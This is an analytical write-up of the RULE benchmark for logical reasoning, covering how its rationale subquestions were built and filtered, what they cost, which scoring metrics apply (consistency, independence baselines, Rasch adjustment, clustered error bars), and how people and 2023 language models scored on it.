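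Of the 100 rationales, 59 were direct (37 contextual and 22 external) and 41 were indirect. Kawabata and Sugawara also classified 100 subquestions that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, had answered incorrectly, and found that 67 were direct, 47 of them contextual. So the model's errors were not concentrated on indirect rationales, which leave the most unstated. With only 100 items in each sample, the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

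The staff party rationale shows that a rationale can pass the matching task without being necessary for rejecting its distractor. It clearly belongs to the option it was written for, since readers would connect tired employees only with lost working time. But the distractor would be a poor answer even if parties exhausted everyone. According to the passage, companies with frequent events are more profitable on average, so any lost working time has apparently not kept their profits down. A model that understood the argument well could reasonably doubt that this rationale was the reason for rejecting the option.

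### Turning rationales into subquestions

Kawabata and Sugawara used InstructGPT to write a question for each rationale to answer. They gave the model the main question and one option. In their example, the main question is what mistake an argument makes, and the incorrect option is that it confuses probability and certainty. InstructGPT produced a question about what evidence shows that the argument does not make this mistake.

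Without the word "not", the question would ask for evidence that the argument does confuse probability and certainty, and it would have no correct answer. InstructGPT tended to leave out such negatives, so Kawabata and Sugawara wrote separate prompts for correct and incorrect options.

The separate prompts did not make every question clear. The eliminative subquestion about Trisha and Jerod asks for evidence that their disagreement over whether the family is no longer traditional "is not valid". Read literally, this means that they disagree without good grounds, but the intended meaning is that they do not disagree about this at all. A reader can probably work that out from the options, but a model's wrong answer may be due to the wording.

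The subquestions are also longer than the main questions, averaging 31.4 tokens compared with 15.5, because each one has to include the content of an option. The subquestions' own options average 23.5 tokens, compared with 17.7 for the main questions. The main questions mostly use a few stock phrases and contain only 1,085 different words, while the subquestions contain 8,843.

One person normally wrote all four rationales for a main question, so differences in style between writers could not reveal the answer. The subquestions share these rationales as their options, so one bad rationale affects every subquestion in the group. Kawabata and Sugawara would have lost many main questions if they had required all four rationales to pass the matching task, so they required only three and replaced the missing one with "None of the above choices".

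If the rationale for option B failed, for example, all four subquestions would offer the other three rationales and "None of the above choices". That last choice would be the correct answer to the subquestion about B, since the remaining rationales explain other options. In the finished dataset, "None of the above choices" appears in 1,102 subquestions and is correct in 222, or 7.4% of all subquestions. InstructGPT did badly on these 222, which, unlike the rest, require a model to identify that no good reason is present.

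### Checking that people can answer them

A subquestion can be confusing even if every rationale in it is specific. Kawabata and Sugawara had three workers answer each subquestion and kept it if at least two were right. They also kept it if all three chose "None of the above choices", which then became the correct answer. Of the 3,824 subquestions, 3,003 (78.5%) passed.

If all three workers guessed at random, at least two would be right 15.6% of the time, so a few unanswerable subquestions may have survived. The rule about unanimous answers can correct a bad rationale, since three people who reject it independently are probably right, but it works only where "None of the above choices" is on the list. In a subquestion with four rationales, workers who thought all four were poor still had to pick one, probably the one about the right option.

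The 3,824 subquestions before this check amount to four for each of 956 main questions, which implies 956 selective and 2,868 eliminative ones. After the check, 785 selective subquestions (82.1%) and 2,218 eliminative ones (77.3%) remained, so people had slightly more trouble with reasons for rejecting an option. Eliminative subquestions make up about 74% of the final set, so a model's overall accuracy on subquestions depends mostly on them.

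Different workers later answered the questions to provide a human score for comparison. That score is probably higher than it would have been on the unfiltered set, because the check had already removed subquestions that people tended to get wrong.

### Yield and cost

The table shows how much material remained after each stage.

| Stage | Main questions | Items | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,200 | 4,800 rationales | |
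| Matching to options | | 3,828 rationales | 79.8% of rationales |
| Building subquestions | 956 | 3,824 subquestions | 79.7% of main questions |
| Checking with people | 943 | 3,003 subquestions | 78.5% of subquestions |

The numbers 3,828 and 3,824 are close only by coincidence. Kawabata and Sugawara lost some valid rationales when they dropped main questions with fewer than three, and they added subquestions whose answer is "None of the above choices". About 63% of the original 4,800 options have a usable subquestion, with an average of 3.18 per main question.

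Workers received $2.00 for writing the four rationales for a main question, $0.30 for matching one rationale, and $1.50 for answering five subquestions.

| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rationales | 1,200 main questions | $2,400 |
| Matching rationales to options | 4,800 rationales | $1,440 |
| Answering subquestions | 3,824 subquestions, three workers each | $3,442 |
| Total | | $7,282 |

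This comes to about $2.42 for each accepted subquestion. Two-thirds of the money went to checking and one-third to writing. The total does not include the pilot studies, the qualification tests, Amazon's fees or the researchers' time. If the workers who provided the human scores received the same rate for answering every main question and subquestion three times, their pay would add about $3,550.

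### Human and model writers

To see whether a model could have written the rationales instead, Kawabata and Sugawara had InstructGPT write rationales for 50 options, mixed these with the human ones and judged which of each pair was better in specificity and necessity. They preferred the human rationale in 35 pairs and the model's in 15. InstructGPT did well when the passage stated the reason clearly but struggled when the reason was only implied. With so few pairs, the true rate at which they would prefer human rationales could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. They were also comparing the model with their own dataset, and although they shuffled the rationales, they may have recognized the model's style.

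Of the 15 human rationales that lost, five did not adequately justify the option. Kawabata and Sugawara concluded that about 10% of the rationales in RULE may be unsatisfactory, based on these five of the 50 sampled. A sample of this size is consistent with a true figure between about 4% and 21%. The estimate may also be too low because it counts only rationales that lost, and a bad human rationale could still beat a worse one from the model.

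Even a 10% share of bad rationales would matter, because the subquestions share their options. If the bad rationales are spread at random, about 34% of main questions with four rationales have at least one bad one (1 − 0.9⁴). A model might then fail a subquestion because of a bad rationale, even if it understands the reasons behind the correct answer.

Current models are far better than InstructGPT at the main questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 99.1% of 633 logical reasoning questions from ten LSATs. The people who wrote RULE's rationales needed 80% to qualify.

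Ku also graded the written reasoning of a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, against LSAC's official explanations for two LSATs, which cover every option of 209 questions. For each of the five options, the model got one point if its verdict matched the official one and another if its reason matched too. It averaged 8.9 points out of 10 when its final answer was correct and 4.7 when its final answer was wrong. Since at most five points could come from verdicts, the model must have matched the official reasons for at least 3.9 of the five options on average when it answered correctly. Official explanations could also supply some of the rationales for a new test, though models may have seen them in training.

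A model's explanations tend to be worse for questions it initially answers incorrectly. In *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions*, Ch'en, Day and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 80 medical questions and explain every option. The professors who had written the questions rated 77.5% of the sets of explanations as very accurate and would have used 66.3% without changes. GPT-4 initially answered five questions incorrectly, and its explanations for those got lower ratings even though it rewrote them after being given the correct answer. Ch'en and colleagues suggest providing the correct answer from the start, as Kawabata and Sugawara did for their human writers.

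Some recent results suggest that models still have trouble with specificity and necessity. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), experts rated the misconceptions that a model proposed to explain students' wrong answers. They gave 45 of the 48 the top rating, and the other three were not specific enough to the wrong answer. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), experts graded a model's explanations of steps in logic problems on a four-point scale. The explanations averaged 3.90 for consistency but only 2.24 for justification, so a model can evidently describe a step correctly without explaining why it is the right step.

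Untrained people may do worse, however. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) rates explanations of unusual outcomes in images for specificity on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations by people averaged 2.29, those by models averaged 3.46, and human explanations revised by GPT-4o averaged 3.63. Specificity there means clear detail, which is not quite the same as fitting only one option. Still, having people draft the rationales and a model sharpen them seems worth trying.

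Using a model to check rationales is riskier, because the rationale can influence the model's verdict. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), models rated an answer as more plausible after reading an argument for it, whether the answer was correct or a distractor. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to write correct answers with deliberately flawed explanations, then had each model judge its own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could mean that the model failed to recognize the flaw or that its explanation wasn't flawed.

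The instructions to the model checker make a large difference. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks explanations of why one answer is worse than another. Its instructions are to fail any explanation that only calls the other answer better or that identifies the wrong error. This checks specificity, but it is easier than it would be for RULE because the researchers planted the errors and the prompt includes the type of error, while ReClor's distractors have no such label.

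Arunkumar V's results suggest a way to check whether a rationale is necessary to the verdict on an option. When model judges considered only whether the reasons for a rejection were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would change the decision. A designer of multiple-choice subquestions could similarly ask a model whether the verdict on an option would change if the rationale were false. No one has tried this on RULE, and options with several flaws would still need special treatment.

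The final check should still involve people. If a designer kept only the subquestions that a model answered correctly, the test would favor that model and probably others like it. It would also lose the subquestions it is meant to find, where people understand a reason and the model does not.

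## Scoring the main question and its subquestions together

Kawabata and Sugawara mark each answer to a main question or subquestion as right or wrong, then compute several scores from these marks. Some scores cover the main questions and the subquestions separately, and others combine the results for each main question with those for its own subquestions. Two models that behave very differently can have identical separate scores.

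### The scores

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Main-question accuracy | right main answers ÷ main questions |
| Subquestion accuracy, pooled | right subquestion answers ÷ subquestions |
| Subquestion accuracy, averaged per main question | the share of right subquestion answers for each main question, averaged over main questions |
| Selective accuracy | right selective answers ÷ selective subquestions |
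| Eliminative accuracy | right eliminative answers ÷ eliminative subquestions |
| Raw gap | main-question accuracy − pooled subquestion accuracy |
| Consistency | main questions with a right main answer and no subquestion wrong ÷ main questions |
| Conditional subquestion accuracy | right subquestion answers ÷ subquestions, calculated once for main questions the model got right and once for those it got wrong |

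Pooled and averaged accuracy differ when some main questions have more subquestions than others. If a model gets all four subquestions right for one main question and fails the only subquestion for another, its pooled accuracy is 80% and its averaged accuracy is 50%. On RULE, the two differ by less than two percentage points. The mix of subquestion types matters more. Because about 74% of RULE's subquestions are eliminative, a model with 90% selective accuracy and 60% eliminative accuracy would have a pooled accuracy of 68%, below the 75% midpoint between the two.

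For the human scores, Kawabata and Sugawara used the majority answer of three workers on each question, which is usually more accurate than a single worker's answer. If each worker were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The advantage grows when several answers all have to be right. One such worker would get all of five questions right 33% of the time, compared with 58% for the majority. A single person would therefore probably score lower than RULE's human figures, especially on consistency.

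### Two models with the same totals

Suppose two models each answer four main questions, each with one selective and three eliminative subquestions. Both models get three main questions and 12 of the 16 subquestions right. The table shows how their answers are distributed.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, main answer | right | right | right | wrong |
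| Model A, subquestions | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Model B, main answer | right | right | right | wrong |
| Model B, subquestions | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Their scores are as follows.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Main-question accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Subquestion accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Raw gap | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 75% | 0% |
| Subquestion accuracy after a right main answer | 100% | 75% |
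| Subquestion accuracy after a wrong main answer | 0% | 75% |

Both models score as well on the subquestions as on the main questions, as Kawabata and Sugawara expect of a model that understands the reasons. But only Model A answers all the subquestions correctly whenever it gets the main question right. It apparently understood three passages and misunderstood the fourth. Model B gets one subquestion wrong on every passage, and it does no better on the subquestions when its main answer is right than when it is wrong.

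These models are the two extremes. Consistency can't be higher than main-question accuracy, so if we have only these totals, it could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

In RULE's format, Model B must also have chosen the same rationale for two subquestions in each group. Each of the four shared options is correct for one subquestion, so a test-taker who used every option once could not get exactly one subquestion wrong.

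Dividing consistency by main-question accuracy gives the share of correctly answered main questions for which the model also answers every subquestion correctly. A model with 50% main-question accuracy and 40% consistency does this for 80% of the main questions it gets right. A model with 90% accuracy and 45% consistency does it for only half, although its consistency is higher.

Conditional accuracy is easy to misread when a model gets most main questions right. Suppose a model answers 80% of main questions correctly, and its subquestion accuracy is 67% after right main answers and 57% after wrong ones. Its overall subquestion accuracy is about 65% (0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 57), two points below its accuracy after right answers. Kawabata and Sugawara compare overall accuracy with accuracy after right answers and find little difference on RULE. Comparing accuracy after right and wrong answers would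 be more informative, since their comparison can reduce a ten-point difference to two points.

### The independence baseline

To judge whether a given consistency is high or low, a scorer needs to know what the model's accuracy alone would produce. The independence baseline is the consistency expected if success on the main question and on each subquestion were statistically unrelated. The probability that several unrelated things all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. For a main question with s selective and e eliminative subquestions, the baseline is therefore

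p(main) × p(selective)^s × p(eliminative)^e

where each p is the model's accuracy on that kind of question. In the example, every accuracy is 75% (assuming that one of Model B's four errors was on a selective subquestion). With one selective and three eliminative subquestions, the baseline is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Model A is far above it and Model B is below it.

Four main questions are too few to conclude much about Model B. If its answers were unrelated to each other, it would have a 34% chance of getting no group fully correct. Model A's result is harder to explain by chance, since a model with unrelated answers would get three or more groups fully correct only about 4% of the time.

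In a real dataset the number of subquestions varies, so the scorer should calculate the baseline for each main question and then average the results. Adding subquestions lowers the baseline even if the model and the difficulty of the questions stay the same:

| Accuracy on every question | 1 subquestion | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
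| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |

Consistency scores are therefore not directly comparable between tests with different numbers of subquestions. The row for guessing gives the chance level. RULE averages 3.18 subquestions per main question, which puts its chance level between 0.3% and 1.8%, depending on how many main questions have only one or two. These figures assume that the model guesses each answer independently. A test-taker who saw four subquestions together and used each rationale once would get all four right by luck one time in 24, compared with one in 256 for independent guesses.

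Consistency can exceed the baseline just because some passages are easier than others. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting any question right on half of the passages and a 55% chance on the other half, and its answers are otherwise independent. Its overall accuracy is still 75%, but its consistency is 41%. Its subquestion accuracy is 80% after right main answers and 59% after wrong ones. The whole difference arises because right main answers are more common on easy passages. Comparing main questions that people find about equally hard would remove some of this effect.

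### A conditional score with a baseline

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional accuracy to look for models that solve a hard problem but fail an easier one. Its test, ConsisEval, has 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, coding and following instructions. One easy question says that John has two houses with three bedrooms each and asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. Solving the hard question requires everything needed for the easy one, plus another step.

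Their consistency score (CS) is the probability that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right:

CS = Σ P(easyᵢ) × P(hardᵢ) ÷ Σ P(hardᵢ)

Each P is the model's chance of answering that question correctly, which Yang and colleagues estimated by asking the question up to 20 times. The sums run over all pairs. Despite its name, this score corresponds to the model's accuracy on subquestions when it has answered the main question correctly, with the main question treated as the hard one.

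Yang and colleagues then compare the score with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the model's ordinary accuracy on the easy questions, which is what the score would be if success on the two questions were unrelated. The upper bound assumes that the model's chance on each easy question is higher than on the hard one by the same amount in every pair. The relative score is the model's position between them:

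relative score = (CS − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

On coding, GPT-4 Turbo had a consistency score of 88.1%, and Llama 2 70B, an older and weaker model, had 74.7%. But GPT-4 Turbo got 85.5% of all the easy questions right, while Llama got only 34.5%. For Llama, solving the hard problem was therefore much stronger evidence that it could solve the easy one, and its relative score was 81.5%, compared with 34.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. Similarly, a conditional subquestion accuracy of 88% would mean little for a model that gets 86% of all subquestions right.

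Multiplying the two chances within each pair is correct only if the two answers are independent within that pair. Under this formula, any excess over the lower bound comes from differences between pairs, as differences between passages raised consistency in the earlier example.

Some of GPT-4's failures on easy questions were slips. In one problem, it worked out that it needed the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, then used the figure for Thursday. Asking each subquestion several times would help separate slips like this from reasons a model regularly gets wrong.

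Yang and colleagues also worked out how the score changes if a model has seen some of the questions in training. Seeing easy questions raises the score, while seeing hard ones lowers it on average, because the model then solves hard questions without being better at the easy ones. This matters for RULE because its main questions and answers were public in ReClor three years before the subquestions came out. A model that had memorized the main answers would have a larger raw gap and probably a lower conditional accuracy.

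### Allowing for unequal difficulty

The raw gap is the difference between a model's scores on two different sets of questions, the main questions and the subquestions. If the subquestions are harder for everyone, a gap will appear even when the model understands the reasons as well as its main answers suggest. On RULE, people score about nine points lower on the subquestions than on the main questions.

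One remedy is to use people as a reference group. Suppose people get 90% of main questions and 80% of subquestions right, while a model gets 80% and 60%. The gap between the two scores is 10 points for people and 20 for the model, so simple subtraction leaves 10 points attributable to the model alone.

But the meaning of a ten-point drop depends on the starting accuracy. Falling from 95% to 85% triples the number of errors, while falling from 60% to 50% raises them by a quarter. Odds take this into account. In the example, people's odds of a right answer fall from 9 to 1 on main questions to 4 to 1 on subquestions, a factor of 2.25. The model's odds on main questions are 4 to 1. Dividing them by 2.25 gives 16 to 9, or an expected accuracy of 64% on subquestions. The model scored 60%, so only four points of its gap remain unexplained.

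This is a rough version of the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It puts the ability of each test-taker, θ, and the difficulty of each question, b, on the same scale. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models with the standard formula:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. Ability minus difficulty, θ − b, is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. With results from enough test-takers, a scorer can estimate the difficulty of every main question and subquestion, then check whether a model does worse on the subquestions than expected for their difficulty.

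Science educators have used this method to compare the answers and reasons in two-tier tests. For example, 2,382 secondary students in Korea and Singapore took an optics test with eight two-tier items. The reasons were consistently harder than the answers, with an average difficulty of −0.02 compared with −0.61. A student of average ability (θ = 0) would have about a 50% chance of getting a typical reason right and about a 65% chance of getting a typical answer right.

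The other test had 12 items on scientific reasoning, and 582 American undergraduates took it. Reasons were slightly harder than answers on the items about combinations, but much easier on those about proportions, where the average difficulty was −0.40 for reasons and 0.57 for answers. Test designers therefore can't assume that reasons are harder than answers. The difference in difficulty could also vary among ReClor's question types.

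In the optics test, topic mattered more than the distinction between answers and reasons. Students' ability to choose answers correlated with their ability to choose reasons at 0.92 on one topic and 0.72 on the other, but their abilities to choose answers on the two topics correlated at only 0.55.

The analysis of these tests set the students' average ability to zero separately for answers and reasons, so the results can't show whether the optics test's questions about reasons were harder or the students were worse at reasoning. Any gap between main questions and subquestions has the same two possible explanations.

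*The Masked Advantage* (2026), on models' knowledge of different cultures, avoids this problem by asking the same question in several languages. It assumes that translation leaves the difficulty unchanged, so b cancels out when a model's results in two languages are compared in log-odds. A subquestion is not a translation of its main question, so its difficulty does not cancel out within one model's results, but it does if the scorer compares the model's log-odds gap between the two questions with another test-taker's gap on the same questions. This comparison measures the model's shortfall on reasons relative to that of people or another model.

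The Rasch model also has assumptions that multiple-choice subquestions may break:

- **No guessing.** The formula lets a weak test-taker's chance fall toward zero, although guessing gives 25%. A common fix is to add a floor, so that the chance becomes 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)).
- **One ability.** Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions. Two models differed by only seven right answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. A single number for ability misses this difference.
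- **No leftover connection between questions.** Once ability and difficulty are known, answers to different questions should be unrelated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checks this by correlating what the fitted model fails to explain about each pair of questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, about 1% of pairs had an adjusted correlation above 0.20, probably because of shared templates or topics. The figure would probably be higher for RULE's subquestions, which share both a passage and a list of options.

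Luo and colleagues also found a bias toward certain answer positions that could distort the scores for a group of subquestions. Two versions of one model got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on a task about humorous changes to names, but one did about 30 points better than the other when the correct option was A and about 35 points worse when it was C. The correct rationale can be in a different position in each RULE subquestion in a group, so a model that favors A would tend to get some right and others wrong regardless of what it understood. Asking each subquestion several times with the options in different orders would reduce this effect.

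### Sampling error when questions share a passage

Any score would have been somewhat different with another selection of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If the n questions are unrelated and a model gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For a model that gets 65% of RULE's 3,003 subquestions right, the standard error is 0.9 points and the margin is 1.7.

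That margin is probably too small, because a model that misunderstands a passage may fail several subquestions at once. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions that belong together:

SE² = SE²(unrelated) + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers every pair of different questions about the same passage, counted in both orders. If the model tends to get such questions right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

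The correction can greatly raise or lower the standard error. The simple formula gives both Model A and Model B a standard error of about 11 points on the 16 subquestions. The correction raises it to 22 points for Model A, whose errors are all in one group, and lowers it to zero for Model B, which has exactly three right answers in every group. Four groups are far too few for either corrected figure to be reliable.

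Miller calculated the correction for real models on several tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the simple error. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it was only 1.1 times the simple error. RULE has about as many subquestions per passage as RACE-H has questions, though its subquestions also share their options. Since no main question has more than four subquestions, the correction could at most double the error, which would raise the margin in the example from 1.7 to 3.4 points.

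Consistency has one result per main question, so the simple formula for the margin of error applies with n = 943. A consistency of 20% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. For the raw gap and conditional accuracy, a scorer can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing 943 main questions at random, allowing repeats and keeping each question with its subquestions, and measuring how much the score varies.

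Two models usually have trouble with many of the same questions, so Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores question by question, which removes some of the noise. In one example, a test needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, assuming the scorer knows each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. If the models answer each question only once, the same formula requires about 3,900 questions. With RULE's 943 main questions, the difference would have to be about six points for the same chance of detection.

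The software library *evalci* (2026) performs clustered and paired calculations on a table of results for individual questions. If researchers publish this table, others can also calculate consistency and conditional accuracy, which they could not do from the totals alone.

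## What people and models scored

Kawabata and Sugawara tested 18 models in 2023, counting different sizes of the same model separately, and people beat all of them on every score. The table shows the scores, in percent, for people and three of the strongest models: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Google's Flan-UL2. Each of the three received five solved ReClor questions before answering.

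| | Main questions | Subquestions | Selective | Eliminative | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5 | 82.6 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 65.3 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 17.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 58.5 | 65.5 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 16.9 |

No one appears to have published results on RULE for newer models, so these scores describe the models of 2023 only.

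Some of the differences between models are too small to matter. Kawabata and Sugawara divided the subquestions into five parts and put different solved examples in the prompt for each. Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by about five points across the parts, so its 0.2-point lead over InstructGPT on the subquestions is not evidence that it is better at them.

### Why the raw gap is misleading

The raw gap between main questions and subquestions is 8.9 points for people, 6.5 for InstructGPT, 20.3 for Llama 2 70B and −7.0 for Flan-UL2. InstructGPT and Flan-UL2 have smaller gaps than people, but this doesn't mean they understand their reasons better. Flan-UL2's gap is negative mainly because it got so many main questions wrong.

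The gap can also grow as a model improves. The smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, got 36.4% of main questions and 35.2% of subquestions right, a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was 3.9 points for the 13-billion version and 20.3 for the 70-billion version, which did far better than the smallest on both kinds of question.

A model can close the gap between its main-question and subquestion scores and still do badly on the reasons. When the five examples in the prompt were subquestions from RULE, InstructGPT scored 70.2% on the main questions and 70.1% on the subquestions. Kawabata and Sugawara expected almost exactly this result from a model that understands the reasons. But InstructGPT got only 63.0% of the eliminative subquestions right, and its consistency was 23.1%, less than half the human figure.

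People found the subquestions harder than the main questions, and their odds of a right answer fell from about 10.8 to 1 to 4.7 to 1. If the models' odds had fallen by the same factor, InstructGPT would have got 53% of the subquestions right and Llama 2 70B would have got 64%. InstructGPT did better than that, with 65.3%, and Llama 2 fell only four points short, with 60.0%.

The selective subquestions help explain this odd result. Because each one names the correct option, a model can get it right even if it would have chosen a different option. InstructGPT got 88.4% of them right, compared with 71.8% of the main questions. People had much less to gain from learning the correct option, and their score rose only from 91.5% on the main questions to 93.0% on the selective subquestions. The total for all subquestions combines the models' gain from being told the correct option with their poor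 results on eliminative subquestions.

### The shortfall on eliminative subquestions

The three models scored three to five points below people on selective subquestions and 21 to 30 points below them on eliminative ones. Eliminative subquestions account for more than 90% of each model's total shortfall across both types, partly because there are nearly three times as many of them as selective ones.

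People also scored 14.1 points lower on eliminative subquestions, which ask why an option is wrong, so some drop is expected from the models. If the models' odds of answering correctly fell by the same factor as people's between the two types of subquestion, InstructGPT would score 68% on the eliminative ones, Llama 2 70B 72% and Flan-UL2 67%. Their actual scores were 10 to 22 points lower. The models therefore had more trouble than people with eliminative subquestions in particular, either because of the negative wording or because they did not identify what was wrong with the distractors.

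Subquestions whose correct answer is "None of the above choices" were especially hard. InstructGPT got 32.0% of them right when its prompt contained examples from RULE. It did better when one of the examples had that answer (40.9%) than when none did (13.7%), so part of the problem was probably that some prompts didn't show it as a correct answer. Because these subquestions are few, removing them would have raised InstructGPT's overall accuracy in that test only from 70% to about 73%.

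### Fine-tuning and chain of thought

The largest gaps came from models that had practiced on ReClor. UnifiedQA, a model for answering many kinds of questions, improved on the main questions after fine-tuning but lost nearly all of its ability to answer the subquestions. These are the scores of its 3-billion-parameter version, in percent:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
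| Main questions | 45.5 | 66.8 |
| Subquestions | 47.9 | 25.3 |
| Selective | 71.6 | 21.8 |
| Eliminative | 39.4 | 26.6 |
| Consistency | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Two smaller versions of UnifiedQA showed the same pattern. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that the fine-tuned models relied on superficial features of ReClor's answer options, which don't help when several subquestions share one list of rationales. A model that ignored the subquestion and always picked the same rationale would get exactly one of the four subquestions in a full group right, or 25%.

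Random guessing would also give 25%, but it fits the results slightly less well. All three fine-tuned versions scored between 19.9% and 21.8% on selective subquestions, a little lower than guessing would normally produce. They seem to have slightly preferred rationales that reject an option, whatever the question was.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole improvement on the main questions. Training on one narrow kind of question can make a model worse at others, so UnifiedQA may have learned something real about arguments while losing its ability to handle the longer, differently worded subquestions. DeBERTa, another fine-tuned model, still got 56.1% of selective subquestions right, but 25.0% of eliminative ones.

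Chain-of-thought prompting with five worked examples lowered InstructGPT's accuracy from 71.8% to 67.8% on the main questions and from 65.3% to 63.2% on the subquestions. The examples explained why the correct option was correct but not why the other options were wrong.

### Consistency and the independence baseline

Kawabata and Sugawara stress that people were more than 30 points ahead of every model on consistency. They do not give an independence baseline, but their totals allow a rough calculation. RULE averages 0.83 selective and 2.35 eliminative subquestions per main question. For InstructGPT, the baseline is therefore about

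0.718 × 0.884^0.83 × 0.571^2.35 = 0.17

or 17%. The same calculation for the others gives these results:

| | Estimated baseline | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 52.9% |
| InstructGPT | 17% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 14% | 17.7% |
| Flan-UL2 | 14% | 16.9% |

The estimates are slightly too low because they treat every main question as having the average number of subquestions. Main questions with one or two subquestions raise consistency more than those with four lower it. If the number of subquestions varies as much as it did in the earlier, half-size version of RULE, the estimates rise by one to three points, and the remaining differences are very small.

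The models' low consistency is therefore roughly what their separate accuracies would produce, and is not evidence of a further failure to connect answers with reasons. The same is true of people, whose right answers were hardly more concentrated on the same main questions than they would be by chance. Most of the gap between people and InstructGPT comes from the eliminative subquestions. If InstructGPT had matched people only on those, its estimated baseline would have been 37%.

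The human figure also depends on majority voting. If the workers' mistakes were unrelated to each other, RULE's human scores would imply that a single worker gets about 82% of main questions, 84% of selective subquestions and 70% of eliminative ones right. That worker's baseline would be about 31%. But several workers probably miss the same hard questions, so voting would help less and a single worker would score somewhat higher. Even so, the gap between InstructGPT and one ordinary worker was probably much smaller than 35 points.

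The earlier version of RULE supports this, because it counted each worker's answer separately. 川畑 and 菅原 report that people got 79.1% of the main questions right and InstructGPT got 73.0%, a difference of only six points. In the final version, which uses majority votes, the difference is nearly 20 points.

### Reasons after right and wrong answers

A model that chooses its answers by working out the reasons should do better on the subquestions when it has answered the main question correctly. Kawabata and Sugawara report subquestion accuracy for main questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy for those it answered incorrectly can be estimated from the totals, assuming both groups have about the same number of subquestions per main question.

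| | After a right main answer | After a wrong main answer (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.9% | 79% |
| InstructGPT | 64.1% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.9% | 60% |
| Flan-UL2 | 66.3% | 64% |

None of these differences is clearly larger than chance could produce. People got so few main questions wrong that their second figure is based on only about 250 subquestions.

There is also a problem with the published figures for InstructGPT. When it had answered the main question correctly, it reportedly got 89.2% of selective and 60.7% of eliminative subquestions right. With RULE's usual mix of the two types, that would be about 68% overall, not the reported 64.1%. If 68% is correct, InstructGPT's accuracy after wrong main answers would be about 58%, which is ten points lower, as one would expect.

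The earlier version of RULE provides better evidence, because 川畑 and 菅原 counted the results after right and wrong answers directly. (They call the model GPT-3, but it is the same version of InstructGPT.)

| | People, right main answer | People, wrong main answer | InstructGPT, right main answer | InstructGPT, wrong main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 93.3% | 83.2% | 86.7% | 79.8% |
| Eliminative | 89.2% | 82.2% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
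| All subquestions | 90.7% | 82.9% | 61.2% | 62.7% |

People scored about eight points higher on the subquestions when they had answered the main question correctly than when they hadn't, while InstructGPT scored slightly lower when it had answered correctly. The margin of error on InstructGPT's difference is about six points, or more if its answers to subquestions on the same passage tend to be all right or all wrong. InstructGPT could therefore do slightly better after correct answers, but probably not by as much as people do.

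The lack of any advantage is surprising, because differences in passage difficulty alone should produce one. Apparently, main questions and their subquestions were hard for InstructGPT for different reasons.

InstructGPT's answers to subquestions of the same main question also show little connection to one another. It correctly answered 138 main questions that had four subquestions, and it got all four subquestions right for 29 of them (21%). It got about 67% of the subquestions in these groups right, and four independent answers at that accuracy would all be right 20% of the time.

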